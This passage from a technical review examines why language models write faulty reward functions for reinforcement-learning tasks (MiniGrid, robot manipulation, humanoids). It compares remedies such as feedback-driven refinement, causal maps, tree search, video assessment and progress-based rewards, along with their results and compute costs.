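
Developers have since released stronger models than those behind most of the published failures.

| Failure | Study | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable rewards for pushing a chair and stacking a cube | Xie and colleagues | GPT-4, March 2023 version |
| No success with rewards based on camera images | Klissarov and colleagues | GPT-4o |
| Under half the human success rate on three two-handed tasks | *RF-Agent* | GPT-4o-mini |
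| Near-zero success on the pot and kettle | Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| About four failed drafts in ten on DoorKey-8×8 | Wang and colleagues | Haiku 4.5, basic prompt |

The DoorKey failure mostly went away with newer models and a fuller prompt. The other failures may not, because they have different causes. Rewards based on camera images may be missing information, and a stronger model doesn't supply it. In the pot task, the effects of physical contact remain hard to predict from the code.

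A stronger model might still choose better reward terms for the pot, because it may have learned more about grasping and lifting. Researchers could check this by repeating Yang and colleagues' unaided test with DeepSeek V4 Pro in place of V3.2. They would need to keep the prompt and training the same and report a success rate for each of the sixteen drafts instead of a single figure for all of them.

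## What feedback, examples and added knowledge change

If a language model writes a bad reward, then writes a good one after being given more information, the lack of that information was probably part of the problem. Each method for improving zero-shot rewards can therefore be used to test why they fail.

This inference can easily be wrong, though, because a method that gives the model training results usually also gives it more attempts, and sometimes more training time or a hint that the researchers wrote after seeing earlier failures. Any of these could explain the improvement.

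The same fault can also have several remedies. A per-step bonus sent the DoorKey agent walking in circles. The model might have avoided that bonus if it had been told the discount factor, given a rule against per-step bonuses, or told that the agent reached the goal only 5% of the time. So even if one of these remedies works, its absence may not have caused the fault.

### Revising rewards on MiniGrid

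Wang and colleagues call their method diagnostic refinement. It works as follows:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a reward function from the basic prompt.
2. An agent trains on it for 500 episodes. If the agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, revision stops.
3. Otherwise, a program compares the success rate and the average reward with fixed thresholds, and may issue a warning such as "reward hacking detected".
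4. The model receives its old code, the results, any warnings and a fixed list of common faults, and writes a new version.
5. After at most three revisions, a new agent trains on the final version for 3,000 episodes.

The first revision of the DoorKey-8×8 draft that rewarded holding the key raised the agent's success rate from 29% to 67%. The second increased the bonuses for the key and the door to 0.5 and added more exploration rewards, and the success rate rose to 78%. The third removed the continuous exploration rewards and penalized the agent for standing still for more than 60 steps, and the success rate reached 99%.

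None of the automatic warnings could have fired in this example, going by the published thresholds. The warning about reward hacking requires a success rate below 20%, the one about weak bonuses a rate below 10%, and the one about stalled progress more than 1,000 episodes. The model must have improved this reward using only the results and the fixed list.

Over ten seeds, refined rewards gave average success rates of 97.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 86.7% on KeyCorridor. They also raised success from 15.8% to 24.3% on UnlockPickup and from 38.2% to 54.4% on LavaGap, though agents on LavaGap still did better without reward shaping (64.4%).

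### Which part of the feedback mattered

To find out what caused the improvement, Wang and colleagues removed parts of the feedback. One version gave the model only the numerical results and asked for a better function. Another added the fixed list of faults but left out the automatic warnings.

| What the model received | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback (first draft) | 58.3% | 31.2% |
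| Results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Results and fault list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Results, fault list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Feedback on results alone, which can show that a reward is failing but not why, helped little on DoorKey. On KeyCorridor, the revised rewards did no better than no shaping (11.7%). Revision may have made them worse than the first drafts, although that drop could be chance.

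The fault list accounts for about two thirds of the difference between the second and last rows on DoorKey and almost four fifths on KeyCorridor. It has three items: a ban on per-step bonuses, an explanation of the action numbers, and a warning that a bonus of 0.1 may be too small. It also includes a recommendation to track progress by position, which is design advice rather than a fault.

The evidence for the automatic warnings is much weaker. On DoorKey, the ten-point gap between the last two rows comes almost entirely from one seed, which scored 1% without warnings and 100% with them. The other nine seeds averaged about 97% without warnings. On KeyCorridor, the gap is 16 points, with a 95% interval from −14 to 47, and repeats of the full method averaged about 50%, below the score without warnings.

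On these tasks, the model seems to have lacked a few general rules about reward design, most of which could have gone into the first prompt. This fits a later comparison by Wang and colleagues, who gave first drafts and revisions the same advice and found no significant gain from revision.

### Extra training and extra attempts

Refinement uses up to 4,500 episodes per reward, compared with 3,000 for a first draft. Without shaping, agents trained for all 4,500 episodes reached only 4.7% on DoorKey-8×8 and 12.9% on KeyCorridor. The extra training improved first-draft results only on KeyCorridor, where it accounts for more than 40% of the apparent benefit of refinement.

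Selection is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gains from refinement. Keeping the best of three drafts gave success rates of 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8, 60.1% on KeyCorridor and 24.3% on UnlockPickup. Refinement did no better on UnlockPickup, and its leads on the other two tasks could be due to chance.

In a further test, the model wrote two drafts from the fuller prompt, the researchers kept the better one, and the model revised it twice using only numerical results. The process used as many model calls and episodes as the maximum for refinement. This version averaged 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for refinement with the same prompt. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the results give no sign that diagnosis works better than choosing among drafts.

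More information about the environment doesn't always help either. The reward code can normally read short descriptions of events, such as "opened door". When the researchers removed these descriptions from the prompt and the code, refined rewards did about as well on DoorKey and better on KeyCorridor, where average success rose from 55.2% to 86.8% over five seeds. They suggest the descriptions led the model to write overly specific rules. The model wrote new reward functions for each condition, so some of the difference may be luck.

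### A false alarm on the running robots

Feedback can also mislead the model. The program warns of reward hacking when the average reward is high but the success rate is low. HalfCheetah and Hopper have no success test, so the program recorded a success rate of zero while the average reward was around 2,000. It issued the warning in every round, and the model responded by removing terms that had been helping the robot.

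Wang and colleagues replaced the warning with a rule that compares the two halves of each short run and reports a problem if the return falls by more than 10% or changes by less than 5%. This stopped the false alarms but hardly changed the scores.

| Reward | HalfCheetah return | Hopper return |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 2,190 | 485 |
| Revised with false alarms | 2,040 | 525 |
| Revised with the new rule | 2,215 | 472 |

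The code is stronger evidence than these scores that the false alarm did harm. The drop on HalfCheetah is small compared with the variation between runs, and on Hopper the rewards written under false alarms had the highest average of the three. Still, a failed remedy can be as hard to interpret as a successful one, since accurate feedback might have helped here.

### Learning which quantities matter

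Yang and colleagues give the language model knowledge before it writes anything. Their Causal Reward World Model maps which quantities, such as an object's position or the force of a grip, affect success in a family of robot tasks.

They begin with about 140 reward functions that Eureka and URDP produced for 14 two-handed tasks. For each function, they train a policy with each of 30 different sets of weights, then record the policy's fitness and how every quantity changes during an episode. Changing the weights is a form of experiment. If policies do better whenever the reward gives more weight to grip, rewarding grip probably helps.

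LimiX, an existing model for finding causes in tables of data, turns the weights and fitness scores into a rough map P. Each entry Pᵢⱼ estimates how strongly quantity j affects quantity i, and has a confidence cᵢⱼ between 0 and 1. The map contains mistakes. For example, in a task where one hand throws a ball to the other, it wrongly included the ball's speed and left out the force of impact.

A second stage corrects the map using the recorded paths. It looks for a map M that makes

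prediction error + λh(M) + γ Σ cᵢⱼ²(Mᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ)²

as small as possible. The first term measures how badly M predicts the next moment of each path. A small neural network can temporarily strengthen or weaken the links in M, so that a brief contact doesn't distort the permanent map. The second term penalizes loops, in which a quantity would indirectly cause itself. The third keeps M close to P where LimiX was confident. With γ = 1, changing an entry by 0.5 costs about 0.2 if its confidence is 0.9, but only 0.0025 if its confidence is 0.1.

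Finally, a program drops the weak links and lists the rest in the prompt with their causes, effects and strengths. The prompt includes instructions to set the coefficient to zero for any quantity with no causal path to the task's score, and to use the strengths as a guide to the other weights. In the pot task, this should remove the misleading term for the pot's upward speed.

### What the map adds, and what it costs

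Yang and colleagues left six tasks out when building the map, and policies trained on the resulting rewards succeeded at those tasks 85% of the time on average. The researchers then tried four worse maps with the same prompt.

| Map in the prompt | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.85 |
| Rough map kept as a rigid constraint | 0.38 |
| No rough map from LimiX | 0.36 |
| No allowance for brief contacts | 0.35 |
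| Language model's own guess | 0.09 |

The map that the language model guessed without any training data did worst. But even with maps built from real training data, the success rate fell by more than half when one part of the method was missing. In both cases, the scores were low partly because a wrong map led the model to delete useful terms.

The map's quantities come from reward functions that Eureka and URDP had already written for similar tasks, so the prompt also gives the model the terms those systems used. A plain list of terms from the most successful functions, with typical weights and no causal links, might help nearly as much as the map. None of the four variants tests this possibility, and the fault list in the MiniGrid experiments shows why such a control is worth running.

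The researchers also built a map from all 20 two-handed tasks and used it for a single robot arm in ManiSkill2. The success rate was 64% for picking up a cube, 89% for opening a cabinet and 80% for turning a faucet. The map evidently carries over to a different robot, but these tasks are weaker evidence that the model needed the map, since GPT-4 had written usable zero-shot rewards for the cabinet door and the faucet in 2023.

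The method needs no revision on a new task, but it requires a lot of computation beforehand. With 140 functions and 30 sets of weights each, the map required 4,200 training runs, or about 50 hours on eight data-centre graphics processors. The 4,200 runs do not include any training that Eureka and URDP needed to produce the 140 functions.

The map saves computation only if it is used for enough tasks. In this study, Eureka needed four rounds of revision on a new task, at about an hour each, so the map would make up for the time spent building it after about 13 tasks. Measured in training runs, that would take about 66 tasks, because Eureka's four extra rounds use only 64 runs. The figure based on time is lower because the researchers ran 80 policies at once when collecting data for the map, which made each run quicker. The tasks must also involve quantities already in the map. For example,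 the map can't help with tasks that involve the flow of liquids until someone adds the relevant variables and trains more policies.

### Searching a tree of rewards

*RF-Agent* changes how the model uses its training results, without adding knowledge about the task. Eureka keeps the best function from each round and discards the rest, so it can get stuck improving a mediocre idea. RF-Agent keeps every function in a tree, where each branch starts from an earlier function, and uses Monte Carlo tree search to decide which one to develop next.

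The search moves down the tree by choosing the branch with the highest value of

Q + λ(√(2 ln(N + 1)/n) + v).

Q is the branch's fitness, rescaled to between 0 and 1. N is the number of visits to the parent and n the number of visits to the branch, so the square root is larger for branches the search has visited less often. The term v comes from the language model's estimate of whether the reward would produce an expert policy. The estimate helps early in the search, when nearly every reward on a hard task may have a fitness of zero.

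Suppose the parent has 20 visits. Branch A has a fitness of 0.8 and ten visits, while branch B has a fitness of 0.4 and two visits. If we ignore v and set λ to 0.5, A scores 1.19 and B scores 1.27, so the search tries B. The weight λ shrinks as the search goes on. At λ = 0.1, A scores 0.88 and B scores 0.57, so the search returns to A.

The model then writes new functions by changing the terms of the chosen function, changing only its weights, borrowing terms from the best functions elsewhere in the tree, reasoning about the series of changes that led to the chosen function, or deliberately trying something different. After training, the search updates the branch's value using the best result below it.

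Eureka and RF-Agent each tried 80 reward functions per task on Isaac Gym, so the number of attempts is unlikely to explain any difference between them. With GPT-4o-mini, the average human-normalised score was 1.70 for RF-Agent and 0.63 for Eureka. With GPT-4o, the scores were 2.68 and 2.00. The cabinet task accounts for most of the gap with both models. Over the other six tasks, RF-Agent leads by 1.25 to 0.83 with GPT-4o-mini and by 1.34 to 1.19 with GPT-4o.

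Better search therefore seems to help the weaker model more. However, although the two methods train on the same number of rewards, RF-Agent makes extra calls to the language model to score each function and rewrite its description.

The result shows that Eureka discards useful information from past results, but it provides little evidence about why first drafts fail. Using that information still takes 80 training runs per task, or 512 on the two-handed tasks, and *RF-Agent* acknowledges that its method doesn't reduce the need for repeated training.

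### Watching the trained agent

A success rate doesn't show whether a robot dropped a package or never reached it. Lee and colleagues give the language model this information through videos.

In the Reward Design Agent (RDA), GPT-5 first divides the instruction into subtasks and writes reward functions with a term for each subtask. After a policy has been trained on each function, GPT-5 uses recordings of the policy to score every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains each score. The system keeps the function with the highest average score. GPT-5 then rewrites any unclear subtasks and revises the reward.

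In one search, a simulated humanoid was supposed to push a package with its hands but leaned on it with its body. GPT-5 detected this in the video and multiplied the reward for moving the package by a new term, equal to the weaker of the two hands' contacts. The robot could then earn that reward only by touching the package with both hands.

RDA and Eureka had similar success rates overall, but policies trained with RDA's rewards followed the instructions more closely. A second model, GPT-4.1, rated how well videos of the trained policies matched the instructions. On the four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70, Eureka 0.47 and the human-written rewards 0.25. Eureka's humanoid, for example, delivered the package by throwing it. The rating may favor RDA, because RDA chose its rewards using a similar model's assessment of similar videos.

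On the package and charger tasks, the researchers also added RDA's features to Eureka one at a time.

| System | Match with instructions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Also continues training from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Also watches videos | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Also divides the task into subtasks (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The videos made the largest difference, and the gain in success doesn't depend on GPT-4.1's assessment. They can also reduce the number of attempts needed. With only two candidates per round, RDA succeeded about as often as Eureka did with its full budget. With one candidate per round it usually failed, so the videos didn't make the model reliable without some selection among candidates.

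Even with 40 training runs per humanoid task, RDA had failures similar to those of the rewards that added all their stages together. When the humanoid had to catch a basketball and throw it at the hoop, the reward for catching discouraged it from learning to throw.

### Asking for progress instead of a reward

*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* shows how much a change in the question can do. Instead of a complete reward, GPT-4o writes a measure of progress, Φ, and a function that works out from the current state which subtask the robot is on. The agent's reward is

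γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + a bonus for success.

Suppose a robot has to reach a peg, grip it and stand it upright, and each stage is worth a third of the total progress. When the robot holds the peg and has turned it halfway, its progress is (2 + 0.5)/3 = 0.83. If it drops the peg and its progress falls to 0.33, it receives a reward of 0.99 × 0.33 − 0.83, or about −0.50, so it can't gain reward by picking up the peg and dropping it again.

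This is potential-based shaping, so the language model can't easily cause flooding even if it measures progress badly. But the potential must be zero at the end, which is awkward because progress would naturally be highest when the task is finished.

The paper also proves that the shaping is equivalent to raising the agent's initial value estimates by Φ(s). A good measure of progress gives the agent a head start, and training can correct the bad initial estimates that a poor one produces. The proof assumes that the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state and action, so it is only a rough guide to agents that use neural networks.

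The method needs no search, so a new task takes one training run. It still succeeded nearly every time on the hole and peg tasks, where Text2Reward stayed below 15%. Its language model had no training results to learn from, so a lack of feedback can't fully explain why Text2Reward's functions failed there. They probably failed partly because Text2Reward asks for a complete reward, which leaves the model to balance the stages against each other. The method does need a success signal and a state that reveals the current stage. For the Ant that runs to a checkpoint and back, position alone wouldn't reveal the stage.

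### What the remedies supply

| Method | What it adds | Training runs per new task |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | General rules, facts about the interface, results | Up to 3 short and 1 full |
| Yang and colleagues | Knowledge of which quantities affect success | Up to 16, after 4,200 to build the map |
| *RF-Agent* | Better use of past results, selection | 80 or 512 |
| Lee and colleagues | Descriptions of behavior, subtasks, selection | 20 or 40 |
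| *Progress Reward Model* | Subtasks and a safe form of reward | 1 |

The counts exclude repeated seeds and final retraining. They also cover tasks of very different sizes, so a run on MiniGrid takes far less compute than one on a humanoid.

Facts about the interface are the easiest to supply, because somebody already knows them. But Haiku's drafts on MiniGrid were missing more than these facts.

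Getting a model to write a structured reward is almost as easy. An example reward in the prompt can provide the structure, and GPT-4 copied conditional stages from example code in this way. But the model may also copy a condition that doesn't suit the new task. Asking for subtasks and a measure of progress instead avoids that risk.

Knowledge of how a robot and its surroundings behave takes much more work to obtain, because the causal map and the videos that supply it both depend on training policies first. The map can help the model write its first reward for a new task, whereas the videos can only help it revise one. The size of the gains suggests that on tasks with a lot of physical contact, the model lacked knowledge that it couldn't get from the environment's code.

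Choosing the best of several drafts gives the model no new knowledge, so it is the most useful control. On DoorKey-8×8, the best of three drafts did nearly as well as refinement, so lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem there. If the best of the unaided model's sixteen drafts for the pot task failed, the case that the model lacked knowledge of that task would be much stronger.
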